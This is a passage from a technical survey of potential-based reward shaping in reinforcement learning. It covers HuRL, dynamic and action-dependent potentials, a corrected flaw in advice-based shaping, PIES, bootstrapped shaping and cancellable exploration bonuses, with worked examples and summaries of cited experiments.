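G_t − Φ(s_t).

The learner subtracts the potential from the return as a baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged if it does not depend on the sampled action. The update multiplies the return by the gradient of log π(a|s), and *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that this gradient averages to zero over the policy's actions. A baseline that depends only on the state therefore contributes zero on average.

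A potential can still change how noisy the updates are. Suppose the policy chooses S→A and S→B with equal probability and always takes the best route afterwards, so the returns are −5 and −6 respectively. In the usual parameterisation, each update adds half the sampled return to the preference for S→A if the policy chose S→A, and subtracts half the return if it chose S→B.

| Φ(S) | Update after S→A | Update after S→B | Average |
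|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | −2.5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| −4 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| −7 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| −40 | 17.5 | −17 | 0.25 |

The average update is always 0.25, but the individual updates vary much more with a potential of −40. The potentials −4 and −7 give equally noisy updates because they are equally far from the average return of −5.5, although only −4 is admissible. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, prove more generally that potential-based shaping leaves the expected policy-gradient update unchanged but can increase the variance of the updates. They count this among the limitations of shaping.

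Potential-based shaping has a serious limitation when success is rare. If the only true reward is at the goal and the policy never gets there, the expected update is zero with or without shaping. Random variation may still change the policy, but the potential does not move it towards the goal on average.

Many policy-gradient programs also learn a value for each state, which they use to estimate the rewards beyond the next few steps instead of relying on complete returns. If they keep these values in a table, shaping is again equivalent to starting the table at Φ, so the potential can guide the policy before the learner first reaches the goal.

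## How good an estimate must be to speed learning

A safe potential can still be useless, and even a perfect one can leave a learner stuck. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko gave a tabular Q-learner V* as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid with a goal in one corner. Every optimal action then has a shaped reward of exactly zero and every other action has a negative shaped reward, so the learner only has to find the actions with zero reward. But when its table entries started at −1 or at 1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps.

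The reason is a mismatch between the shaped rewards and the starting values. Let Q₀ be the starting value of every entry and R′ the true reward plus the shaping reward. The first update moves an entry towards R′ + γQ₀, so the entry rises only if

R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀.

If Q₀ is −1, the threshold is negative, and a poor action with a slightly negative shaped reward can exceed it. The learner then keeps repeating a poor action it happened to try early. If Q₀ is 1, even the best action falls below the threshold, so the learner has to try every action, often several times. At Q₀ = 0, the learner converged quickly but took much longer to settle, because an untried action still looked as good as the best one. By this argument, the ideal starting value is just below zero.

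### Scale and offset

A neural network's starting value estimates, Q₀, are hard to set, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state raises the reward on every ordinary step by b. If the true reward per step is usually r, the right choice is b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, which cancels the effect of both r and Q₀.

One test used a grid, with distance to the goal as the potential and a reward of 1 at the goal. For each of three starting values, only the matching offset led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. A second test used a neural network in Mountain Car, where the learner has to rock a car out of a valley and gets −1 per step. The network solved the task reliably only with an offset of b = 0 or b = 1, and b = 1, which cancels the −1, gave the best policies.

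With γ = 0.95, Q₀ = 0 and a reward of −1 per step, the shift lowers every non-terminal potential by 20. As a side effect, the last step of every episode gains 20, even if the episode ran out of time. On the grid, some runs with this reward learned very quickly, while others kept returning to where an earlier episode had timed out.

The scale of the potential also matters. Suppose the only true reward is 1 at the goal and Q₀ = 0. A step from s into the goal has a shaped reward of 1 − Φ(s), which should be positive, and a step into any other terminal state has a shaped reward of −Φ(s), which should be negative. Φ(s) must therefore lie between 0 and 1. If it is greater than 1, the first visit to the goal lowers the Q-value of the action that led there.

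Discounting can also turn small improvements into penalties. On a 25 × 25 grid, a normalised distance potential rises by 1/48 with each correct step. At γ = 0.95, the shaping reward for that step is 0.95 × (Φ + 1/48) − Φ, which is negative once Φ exceeds about 0.4. Müller and Kudenko therefore use an exponential potential such as 32^Φ. A correct step then multiplies the potential by 32^(1/48), or about 1.07, which outweighs the discount everywhere on the grid.

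### What an accurate estimate can save

These conditions concern a learner's first few updates. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) studies how much a good estimate can reduce total exploration. It starts from UCBVI, an algorithm that learns a model of the task and adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions. UCBVI reliably finds a good policy, but in the worst case it has to explore every state.

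This version of the algorithm assumes that the trainer has an estimate Φ and a factor β ≥ 1 such that V*(s) ≤ βΦ(s) in every state, which means βΦ is admissible. It scales the exploration bonus by Φ instead of by the largest possible return, and it caps the value of each state at βΦ(s).

The cap lets the learner rule out whole regions. Suppose the best action in a state is worth 10, and another action leads, without reward, to a state with Φ = 4. If β = 1.5, that state is worth at most 6, so the learner soon stops going there and never explores the states beyond it. If β = 3, the cap is 12, so the learner can't rule the state out. Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues proved a bound on regret, the total reward lost compared with optimal play. Its main term grows with the square root of the number of states that remain after this pruning, rather than the number of all states.

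In simulated mazes, the benefit was largest when the learner started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because the estimate ruled out the other half. It was smaller when the learner started at one end and had only one way to go. Setting β to 1.2 or 1.5 gave similar results in the corridors, but a very large β slowed learning. These estimates were unusually good because the experimenters made them by multiplying V* by random factors.

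The algorithm does not use the estimate as a shaping reward, so the result does not show that potential-based shaping brings the same savings. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) bounds the regret of a learner that uses a potential, and one term of the bound grows with the square of the potential's size.

### A limit of two

Potential-based shaping can make only a modest difference for one family of algorithms. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (Dai and Walter, 2019) considers learners that maximise their average reward per step, with rewards between 0 and r_max. The hitting cost from one state to another is the expected total of r_max − r on the way, under the best policy for getting there. The maximum expected hitting cost, κ, is the largest such cost between any two states. It measures how much reward a learner can lose by being in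 the wrong state. When κ is at least 1, the regret bound of UCRL2, another optimistic algorithm, is proportional to κ.

Shaping without a discount changes the cost from s to s′ by Φ(s) − Φ(s′) and the cost of the return trip by the opposite amount, so the round trip costs the same as before. Suppose it costs 10 to get from s to s′ and 2 to get back. The larger cost is lowest when the potential makes both trips cost 6. If the return trip were free, a potential could make both trips cost 5, half of 10. In general, the larger of two costs is at least half their sum, so shaping can't reduce κ by more than half. It can't more than double κ either, since the opposite potential would then reduce the new κ by more than half.

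The theorem requires a finite κ, an optimal average reward below r_max, and a potential that keeps all rewards within the original range. Halving κ halves the regret bound and quarters the corresponding bound on the number of samples. But Dai and Walter point out that shaping might matter more for other algorithms. A good potential can help a Q-learner with low starting values far more than it helps UCRL2, because UCRL2 already explores systematically.

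### Planning heuristics and A* distances as potentials

Gehring and colleagues tested two standard planning heuristics, h-FF and h-add, as potentials. Both come from a relaxed version of the task in which no action undoes what an earlier one achieved, and neither is admissible. They trained a neural network on small tasks in eight domains, 20 times per setting, and then used its value function to guide greedy best-first search on other tasks, many of them larger. The table gives the averages for h-add in four domains, each with 250 test tasks.

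| Domain | Goals reached in training: no shaping | Goals reached in training: h-add | Tests solved: h-add, no training | Tests solved: training, no shaping | Tests solved: training with h-add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 362 | 527 | 126 | 73 | 187 |
| Ferry | 516 | 976 | 138 | 40 | 234 |
| Gripper | 275 | 673 | 250 | 48 | 250 |
| Logistics | 93 | 502 | 106 | 0 | 54 |

Shaping clearly helped the learner reach goals during training, although in one of the other domains h-add made no difference (198 goals against 211). The test scores are harder to interpret because the final value function is the heuristic plus a learned correction, so a network that had learned nothing would do about as well as h-add alone. In logistics, the learner reached more than five times as many goals with shaping, but its corrections made h-add worse, and the search solved half as many tasks.

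Yang, Preuss and Plaat (2021), in *Potential-based Reward Shaping in Sokoban*, set the potential of each state to minus the length of A*'s solution from that state. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so a box in a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. On 100 puzzles with one box, shaping made learning about four times faster. On 100 puzzles with two boxes and 60 with three, the shaped learner could solve the puzzles within 50,000 steps, while the unshaped learner solved only about a fifth of them.

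The reward was not strictly potential-based. It left out the learner's discount factor (γ = 0.99), and its penalty for making a puzzle unsolvable was not a difference of potentials. The estimates were also far better than most trainers could get, because A* had to solve the puzzle from each state the learner reached. Yang and colleagues note that the method fails on puzzles too hard for A*, which are the ones where a learner would be most useful.

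### Letting the estimate replace the far future

Potential-based shaping keeps the original discount factor, so the learner still has to work out the distant consequences of its actions, even if the potential Φ already accounts for them. This is true even when Φ equals the optimal value function V*, where looking one step ahead would be enough to act optimally.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method, HuRL, that does. They write h for the estimate, but it is a guess at V* and not a remaining cost, so it is a potential, Φ. HuRL changes both the reward and the discount factor:

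reward: r + (1 − λ)γE[Φ(s′)],  discount factor: λγ.

The trainer chooses λ between 0 and 1, where λ = 1 leaves the task unchanged. At λ = 0, the learner looks only one step ahead and picks the action with the highest r + γE[Φ(s′)]. For values in between, it learns about the near future from experience and relies on the estimate for the rest. If γ = 0.99, rewards matter over roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps, and λ = 0.95 shortens this to about 17.

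HuRL amounts to a deliberate discount mismatch. It ranks policies exactly as they would rank if the trainer paid the usual shaping reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to a learner that discounts by λγ. A bad estimate can therefore change the optimal policy. Take the example graph with γ = 1 and potentials of −6, −7, −3 and 0 for S, A, B and G. These are the returns of a poor policy that goes from S straight to B and from A back to S. The optimal values are −5, −4, −3 and 0. In the HuRL task, the moves from S have the values

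S→A: −1 − 7(1 − λ) − 4λ = −8 + 3λ,  S→B: −3 − 3 = −6.

The learner prefers the worse route through B whenever λ is below two-thirds. If Φ(A) were −1,000, λ would have to exceed 0.999 for the learner to prefer the better route. Ordinary shaping would leave the optimum unchanged in both cases.

### Regret and bias

Cheng and colleagues split the loss of any policy π into a part that training can remove and a part that it cannot. Let V_λ(s) be the optimal value in the HuRL task, and let L(s,a) be the amount by which action a falls short of it:

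L(s,a) = V_λ(s) − r − (1 − λ)γE[Φ(s′)] − λγE[V_λ(s′)].

L is never negative, and it is zero for the best action in the HuRL task. If V^π is the true expected return of π, a telescoping sum gives

V_λ(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E Σ γᵗ[V_λ(s_t) − r_t − γV_λ(s_{t+1})],

because all the V_λ terms on the right cancel except the first. On average, each bracket equals L(s_t,a_t) + (1 − λ)γ[Φ(s_{t+1}) − V_λ(s_{t+1})]. Adding V*(s₀) − V_λ(s₀) to both sides shows that the true loss, V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀), is the sum of

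regret = E Σ γᵗL(s_t,a_t),

bias = V*(s₀) − V_λ(s₀) + (1 − λ)γE Σ γᵗ[Φ(s_{t+1}) − V_λ(s_{t+1})].

Training reduces the regret, and a smaller λ makes that easier because the learner doesn't have to look as far ahead. The bias remains even if the learner solves the HuRL task perfectly, unless λ = 1 or Φ = V*. On the example graph with λ = 0.5, a perfect learner has a regret of 0 and a bias of 1, which is the loss from taking the wrong route.

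The regret weights the state at step t by γᵗ rather than (λγ)ᵗ, so the learner needs to act well far beyond its shortened horizon. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend algorithms such as Q-learning, which learn about every state they visit.

They illustrate the bias with a row of ten cells. The learner starts in cell 3, near a small reward on the left. The best policy goes right, through a penalty, to collect more later. With γ = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and an estimate of zero everywhere, the learner goes left. If the trainer then uses the values of this short-sighted policy as the estimate, the learner still misses the best policy at λ = 0.5. The values of a random policy work much better because they rise and fall along the row as V* does, even though the random policy earns less from the starting cell.

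### Raising λ during training

HuRL raises λ during training to limit the damage from a bad estimate. The learner always acts in the real task, and the program recalculates the stored rewards with the current λ before each round of updates. Early on, the estimate guides the learner. As λ approaches 1, the task it trains on becomes the original one and the bias disappears.

Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on five simulated robots, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous control, as the underlying learner. In one task, an arm had to move its tip to a target and received a reward of −1 per step until it did. The estimate was mainly −100 times the distance to the target. HuRL learned quickly, while plain SAC and SAC with potential-based shaping performed poorly. In the other four tasks, the estimate came from a network trained on about 500,000 steps recorded from 50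 earlier policies. HuRL usually learned much faster than SAC, but the gain was small for one robot, and for another HuRL may have settled on a worse policy.

Potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping at all. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it changed the scale of the rewards, to which SAC is very sensitive, and did not shorten the horizon. However, the comparison was not quite even, because they tuned λ separately for each task but report no tuning of the potential's scale or offset. In the arm task, γ was 0.9, so no true value could be below −10, yet the potential was −21 when the arm's tip was 0.2 units from the target.

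Further tests support the explanation that HuRL works by shortening the horizon. On a hopping robot, performance fell when λ rose above 0.98. Setting the estimate to zero everywhere brought no improvement, so the information in the estimate mattered too. HuRL also helped in about half of 16 video games and made little difference in most of the others.

In three of the five robot tasks, the best schedule that Cheng and colleagues found kept λ nearly constant, at 0.5, 0.95 and 0.99. Those learners never trained on the original task, so the guarantee at λ = 1 did not apply to them. They learned fastest when they relied on the estimate throughout training, and only the estimate's quality limited the bias.

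### Why pessimistic estimates suit HuRL

If the estimate is within ε of V* in every state, apart from a constant offset, the bias is at most ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 this is about 35ε, and few trainers could guarantee a small error in every state anyway. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked at which errors do harm. They proved that the bias is at most (1 − λ)γ times the sum of two discounted totals:

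- V* − Φ, added up over the states that an optimal policy visits;
- Φ − V_λ, added up over the states that the trained policy visits.

Estimates that are too high are harder to control than estimates that are too low, because they do harm wherever the learner goes, and nobody knows in advance where that will be. Estimates that are too low do harm on the best route.

An improvable estimate removes it. As defined earlier, an estimate is improvable if every state has an action with r + γE[Φ(s′)] ≥ Φ(s). That action's reward in the HuRL task plus λγE[Φ(s′)] also equals r + γE[Φ(s′)], so a policy that always takes such an action earns at least Φ(s) from every state. Therefore V_λ(s) ≥ Φ(s), and the second total cannot be positive. At λ = 1 the same argument gives V*(s) ≥ Φ(s), so an improvable estimate is also pessimistic, meaning that it never exceeds V*.

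Search needs the opposite, an admissible estimate, so that A* does not stop too early. Optimistic errors only slow the search, since it replaces them with real costs when it follows the route. In HuRL, with λ fixed below 1, experience never fully replaces the estimate. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a learner can either take a reward of 6 and finish, or enter an empty room that is worth nothing but has Φ = 10. At λ = 0.5, it receives 4.5 for entering the room and again for every step it stays, a discounted total of 8.2. It therefore enters the room and stays forever, however often it has found the room empty. It takes the 6 only when λ exceeds 0.83. If the room had Φ = −10 instead, the learner would take the 6 at any λ.

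*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) uses the HuRL framework to study a similar problem, the effect of false positives in rewards from models that interpret images and text.

A pessimistic estimate does not necessarily speed learning. The values of any policy are improvable, because the policy's own action in each state satisfies the condition. The misleading potentials on the example graph, −6, −7, −3 and 0, are therefore improvable, and so are the short-sighted policy's values in the row of cells. Both fail because they are much too low on the best route. The experiments also offer little support for extra pessimism. When Cheng and colleagues assigned the lowest recorded return to unfamiliar states, one robot did slightly better and two did worse, although this crude method did not meet the conditions of their theorem.

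### Consistent and improvable at once

A trainer might hope for an estimate that suits both search and HuRL. For γ below 1, only V* itself qualifies. Consistency requires Φ(s) ≥ r + γE[Φ(s′)] for every action, and improvability requires Φ(s) ≤ r + γE[Φ(s′)] for at least one. Together they give

Φ(s) = the largest r + γE[Φ(s′)] over all actions,

which is the Bellman equation for V*. To see that it has no other bounded solution, let D be the largest difference between Φ and V* in any state. Both satisfy the equation, and its right-hand side shrinks differences by at least a factor of γ, so D ≤ γD. Since γ is below 1, D must be zero.

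This can fail when γ = 1. Suppose a learner can either wait or finish, and both give a reward of 0. The true value is 0, but Φ = 5 satisfies both conditions because waiting leads back to a state with an estimate of 5.

### Choosing an estimate

When V* is unknown, the direction in which an estimate of it should err depends on how the estimate will be used. For A*, or for a learner that uses the estimate as a cap or a starting value, the estimate should be too high rather than too low, and relaxed problems supply such estimates. For HuRL, it should be improvable and as high as possible along good routes. The recorded returns of a competent policy are a good source, provided that the policy visits the states on those routes. A heuristic from a relaxed problem is risky for HuRL because it may overrate dead ends that the relaxation ignores. For potential-based shaping, the trainer can focus on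 ranking states correctly and then adjust the scale and offset.

A trainer can also use an upper and a lower bound together. On the example graph, the consistent heuristic gives upper bounds of −4, −3, −2 and 0, and the poor policy's returns give lower bounds of −6, −7, −3 and 0. The gap is widest at A, the state the poor policy misjudged. Reboul and Halconruy (2025), in *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, compute both bounds from recorded data and use them in place of the single estimate and factor β in UCBVI-Shaped. Their regret bound depends on the widest gap and on the overall range of the values. In small simulated tasks, the method had substantially lower regret than UCBVI and UCBVI-Shaped. To guarantee that the bounds are valid, they assume the policy that recorded the data had some chance of visiting every state.

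## Estimates that change, depend on actions or come as live advice

The potentials discussed so far assign each state one fixed number. In practice, a model that supplies the potential may keep learning during training, an expert may know which actions are good but not how good each state is, and a person watching may simply approve of some moves. Researchers have extended the shaping theorem to such cases, but one published extension was wrong.

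### Potentials that change during training

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, let the potential depend on time as well as on the state:

F = γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t).

Here t is the time when the learner arrived in s, and t′ is when it arrived in s′. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the learner can settle even if the potential never does, contrary to what some researchers had believed, and demonstrated this with random potentials. The learner receives γΦ(s′,t′) when it enters s′, and the next step subtracts the same Φ(s′,t′), even if the program has revised its estimate of s′ in the meantime. The potentials in between therefore cancel as before, and the total is −Φ(s₀,t₀), under the usual conditions at the end of an episode.

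The cancellation fails if the program looks up the potential again when the learner leaves. Suppose a potential measures novelty, and its value at A is 3 when the learner arrives but drops to 0 because of the visit. The correct formula adds 3 on arrival and subtracts 3 on departure, but with a fresh lookup the program subtracts 0. If the novelty of A recovers before the next visit, the learner can gain reward by circling between S and A, as it could with the plain bonus for entering A.

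A replay buffer, which stores past moves for the learner to train on again, can cause the same error. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two ways to update the stored rewards. If the program recalculates the potential of the state a move reaches but keeps the old potential of the state it leaves, the two no longer match and the guarantee is lost. If it recalculates both with the current potential function, each batch has a correct static shaping reward. The learner then trains on a series of different tasks that share the same optimal policies, although the shifting values may still destabilise a neural network.

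A changing potential also breaks Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting values. Suppose all potentials start at zero, and the program raises Φ(A) to 3 before the learner first moves there. With γ = 1, that move raises the shaped learner's entry for S→A by 3η more than it would for a learner that used the old potentials as starting values. The entry for S→B gets no such increase, so the two learners may choose different actions next. Resetting the table at every change would discard what the learner has learned. Devlin and Kudenko conclude that no choice of starting values can reproduce a changing potential. For a single learner, the difference affects only exploration. In a game, it can also affect which equilibrium the players reach, though the set of equilibria stays the same.

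The theorem gives the shaped action values at time t as Q*(s,a) − Φ(s,t), but an ordinary table does not store the time at which each entry was updated. Suppose Φ(S) is 5 when a learner updates S→A, and has fallen to 0 when it updates S→B. With γ = η = 1, the other potentials at zero and correct entries at A and B, the entries are −5 − 5 = −10 for S→A and −6 − 0 = −6 for S→B. A learner that always takes the highest entry will keep choosing S→B, the worse route, unless a random move makes it try S→A again and correct the −10. If the potential rises instead, the outdated entry is too high, so the learner tries that action again and corrects it.

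*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites the 2012 theorem to justify improving its potential throughout training. The theorem guarantees that these changes don't alter the optimal policy, but the learner still has to explore enough to replace its outdated values.

### Potentials for actions

Advice is often about actions, such as "turn left here". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended potentials to pairs of states and actions:

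F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a),

where a′ is the learner's next action. This is their look-ahead form. A second form, look-back advice, uses the previous action instead.

The sum still telescopes, but the remaining term now depends on the action. The optimal action values of the shaped task are

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s,a),

so the learner must add the potential back when it chooses an action:

best action in s = the action with the largest Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a).

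Suppose an adviser recommends S→A on the example graph by giving it a potential Φ of 3, with all other potentials at zero and γ = 1. After training, the shaped entries are −5 − 3 = −8 for S→A and −6 for S→B. A learner that takes the higher entry chooses S→B, even though S→A is both the recommended move and the better one. Adding Φ back to the entries restores −5 and −6.

Early in training, the added term makes the advice useful. If the table starts at zero, the learner compares 3 with 0 and tries S→A first. The shaping reward then removes this advantage from the learned values, so bad advice does not change the final choice.

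However, the reward alone no longer guarantees the same optimum, because two policies that start with different actions get different shaping totals. The learner has to correct for this difference. A basic policy gradient has no table of values to add Φ to, so a trainer cannot give it this reward alone and expect the same optimum.

### Turning any advice into a potential

Some advice is awkward to express as a potential. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other and γ = 1, the shaping reward is 1 − 1 = 0, so the encouragement disappears. The expert would prefer to state the reward directly.

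In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way to do this. Let R† be any advice reward, such as 1 for every move an expert approves of. Alongside its ordinary values, the learner trains a second table on the negative of the advice:

Φ(s,a) ← Φ(s,a) + β[−R†(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)],

where β is a learning rate. The current entries of this table serve as the potential. If the policy stays fixed and the table settles, Φ(s,a) equals −R†(s,a) plus the average of γΦ(s′,a′). The average shaping reward, γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a), is therefore R†(s,a), which is what the expert wanted to pay.

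Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that this kept the optimal policy unchanged as long as Φ started at zero. They tested it on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and an advice reward of 1 for every move right or down. A learner that received this reward directly got worse over time, because it found a way to collect the reward forever. With the learned potential, the learner reached the goal and learned much faster than without advice. The method also did best in a task where a cart balances a pole.

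However, the claim of invariance conflicts with the converse of the shaping theorem. Once the potential has settled, the learner receives R† on average. If R† would change the optimum when given directly, it should also change it when given through a potential.

### The step that fails

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. The 2015 proof adds up the shaping rewards from time 0 and correctly obtains −Φ₀(s,a) for the first state and action. It then uses this result for every state and action, and concludes that the learner should choose the largest

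Q(s,a) + Φ₀(s,a).

With Φ₀ = 0, no correction seems necessary. But for a decision at time t, the sum starts at time t, and the remaining term is −Φ_t(s,a). By then the second table has learned from the advice and is no longer zero. The correct rule is to choose the largest

Q(s,a) + Φ_t(s,a).

The telescoping is sound, but the mistake is to apply the result for the first decision to all later ones. This would be harmless if the potential depended only on the state, because Φ_t(s) is the same for every action in s.

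On the example graph with γ = 1, suppose the advice is a reward of 2 for moving from S to B, and the learner at A goes on to B. The second table settles at −2 for S→B and zero for the other moves on the two routes. The shaped values are −6 + 2 = −4 for S→B and −5 for S→A. The 2015 rule picks S→B, as it would if the trainer added the bonus directly to the reward. Adding the current Φ gives −6 for S→B and −5 for S→A, so the learner picks S→A, the better route.

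Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the problem on a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and an expert who rewarded moves away from it. The 2015 method never learned the optimal policy, even when they increased the rate of random moves. Earlier tests had not revealed this because they used good advice. With the corrected rule, the learner found the optimal policy.

The corrected rule also made good advice useless. On the same grid, a learner with an expert who rewarded moves towards the goal was slower than one without advice. This happened because of a delay between the two tables. Suppose the advice reward for S→A is 2, β = 0.5, γ = η = 1, and both tables start at zero. On the first visit, the shaping reward is 0 − 0 = 0, and the update lowers Φ(S,A) to −1. The next time the learner compares its actions, the recommended move has a penalty of 1 and no bonus to offset it. On the second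 visit, the shaping reward is 1, but Φ falls to −1.5, which leaves a penalty of 0.5. The penalty disappears only as the second table settles, and until then it discourages the move the expert recommended.

### Advice that fades

Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed keeping the advice out of the reward. In their method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the learner trains Q on the true reward alone and still trains Φ on the negative of the advice. It chooses the action with the largest

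Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a).

The minus sign turns Φ back into support for the advised actions. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero, where C is a constant chosen by the trainer. With the earlier bad advice for S→B, the learner eventually compares −5 for S→A with −6 + 2ξ for S→B, so it prefers the worse route while ξ is above one half and the better route once ξ falls below one half.

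PIES found the optimal policy on the small grid despite the bad expert. On that grid, on the 20 × 20 grid and in the pole-balancing task, it learned faster with good advice than a learner without advice did. But Behboudian and colleagues tuned C separately for each kind of advice, and on the small grid the best value was 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. A trainer who does not know whether the advice is good has to guess how quickly to fade it out. The guarantee also covers little of what happens before ξ reaches zero, so training must continue for long enough afterwards.

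### Potentials that a learner builds for itself

A trainer without an expert can use the learner's own value estimates. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, set the potential to kV(s), where V(s) is the learner's highest current action value in s and k is a constant. They proved that exact updates converge if

−1 < k < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

The state values then settle at V*(s)/(1 + k), and the action values at Q*(s,a) − kV*(s)/(1 + k). The correction is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't change the optimal policy.

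At γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. Adamczyk and colleagues tested values of k from 0.5 to 10 on 40 Atari video games, and about 2 worked best overall. The median score rose from about 45% to 60% of human level. With the best k for each game, the method improved scores by more than 10% in 21 games and reduced them in six. Choosing the best of six settings after seeing the results probably makes these per-game counts too favorable.

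The learning rate may explain why such large values can work, since the proof covers full updates and the Atari learner made small ones. Take a state whose only action ends the episode with a reward of 1, and let k = 2. Each new target for V is then 1 − 2V. If every update overwrites the old value, V goes from 0 to 1, −1, 3 and −5, and the swings keep growing. With a learning rate of 0.1, V settles at one third, which is V*/(1 + k).

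A self-built potential contains no new information about the task. If the only reward is at the goal and the values start at zero, the potential stays at zero until the learner first reaches the goal. Adamczyk and colleagues also show that, for a simple way of learning state values, the method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + k and dividing the rewards by the same number. Some of the benefit may therefore come from faster updates.

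### Exploration bonuses that the learner has to pay back

Many trainers reward novelty to make the learner explore. Such a bonus, often called intrinsic motivation, can change which policy is optimal. In the "noisy TV" problem, for example, an agent rewarded for unpredictable observations stops to watch a screen of random images.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* converts almost any such bonus into a safe one. The learner receives the bonuses F₀, F₁, … as usual until the last step of an episode of N steps. On that step, its extra reward is

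−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

This cancels all the earlier bonuses when discounted back to the start, so the bonuses in every episode total zero. The paper calls the method potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). It works if no bonus depends on later actions, because at any decision the deduction for earlier bonuses is already fixed, and any new bonus adds a deduction of equal discounted value. This condition excludes empowerment, a bonus based on how much the agent's future actions can affect the world.

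The bonus helps only until the learner discovers the repayment. The paper presents the long delay before the repayment as an advantage, since the learner follows the bonuses early in training and ignores them later. But the large penalty at the end can also teach the learner that the places it reaches late in an episode are bad, when these are often the ones it most needs to explore. A normalised version therefore subtracts the average bonus from each step before the last, so the expected repayment is about zero.

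The paper tested both versions in a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus was α divided by the number of visits to a state in that episode. The table shows how many training steps, in millions, each learner needed before its performance settled.

| Setting | Normalised PBIM | Basic PBIM | Plain bonus | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | 1.67 | 2.29 | 1.46 | 2.95 |
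| α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | 1.67 | never | 2.88 | never |
| α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | 1.26 | never | 6.07 | never |

The normalised version helped most where the plain bonus most often changed the optimal policy. In the mildest setting, the plain bonus was slightly faster.

Bonuses are hard to cancel at the end of a long episode. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step of a 640-step episode requires a penalty of about 615 on the last. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) generalises the method to allow each bonus to be cancelled earlier, for instance after a delay of D steps. A short delay keeps the penalties small but gives the learner less time to benefit from the bonus, and with D = 0 there is no bonus.

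Forbes and colleagues later tested these methods and PIES in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are extremely rare. None of them did better than the plain exploration bonus. They proposed action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS) instead, which changes a bonus only when it would make a worse action look at least as good as the best one, or make one of the best actions look worse. On the example graph, a bonus of 2 for S→B would make the worse route look better. Since that route is worse by 1, ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 1.

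ADOPS did better than the plain bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. It does not have to take the bonus back later, and it works for tasks without episodes. But the ideal version uses the true task's optimal values, which the learner does not know. In practice, ADOPS uses the learner's current estimates, so an error in them can remove a useful bonus or leave a harmful one in place.

### Whether a learner can gain by changing the estimate

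A learner cannot gain within an episode by influencing a state potential if the program later subtracts exactly what it added, because the net amount added depends only on the potential at the start.

By the next episode, however, the learner's earlier behaviour may have changed the potential of the start state. Suppose the potential is the learner's own value estimate and γ = 1. If a bad episode lowers the estimate for S from −5 to −8, that episode earns 3 less true reward, but each later episode has a shaping total of 8 instead of 5 until the estimate recovers. A learner has a reason to exploit this if it maximises its reward over many episodes, but not if it treats each episode separately.

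Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, remove this incentive by defining the potential on the learner's entire history h, including all earlier episodes:

F = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1}).

The sum now telescopes over all of training, leaving only the potential before the learner has done anything. Lidayan and colleagues proved that, in systems that train a learner to learn well across many tasks, such shaping does not change which way of learning is best.

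Ordinary training looks for a policy that does well in each episode. For this setting, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* also requires that φ be bounded and never fall as training goes on. The number of different states the learner has visited so far meets both conditions. On a grid with 25 cells, this number can rise by at most 25 over all of training, so no policy can keep collecting the gain. The paper's guarantee is approximate. For any tolerance, after some point in training, the best policy under the shaped reward falls short of the true optimum by no more than that tolerance.

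Many estimates that depend on the learner do not meet these conditions. For instance, the prediction accuracy that Wang rewarded in the household tasks could rise and fall in every episode. A potential equal to the highest accuracy so far in training would be bounded and could never fall. Once the model had set a record, returning to an easily predicted situation would bring no further gain.

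## Failures of hand-built and human-given progress rewards

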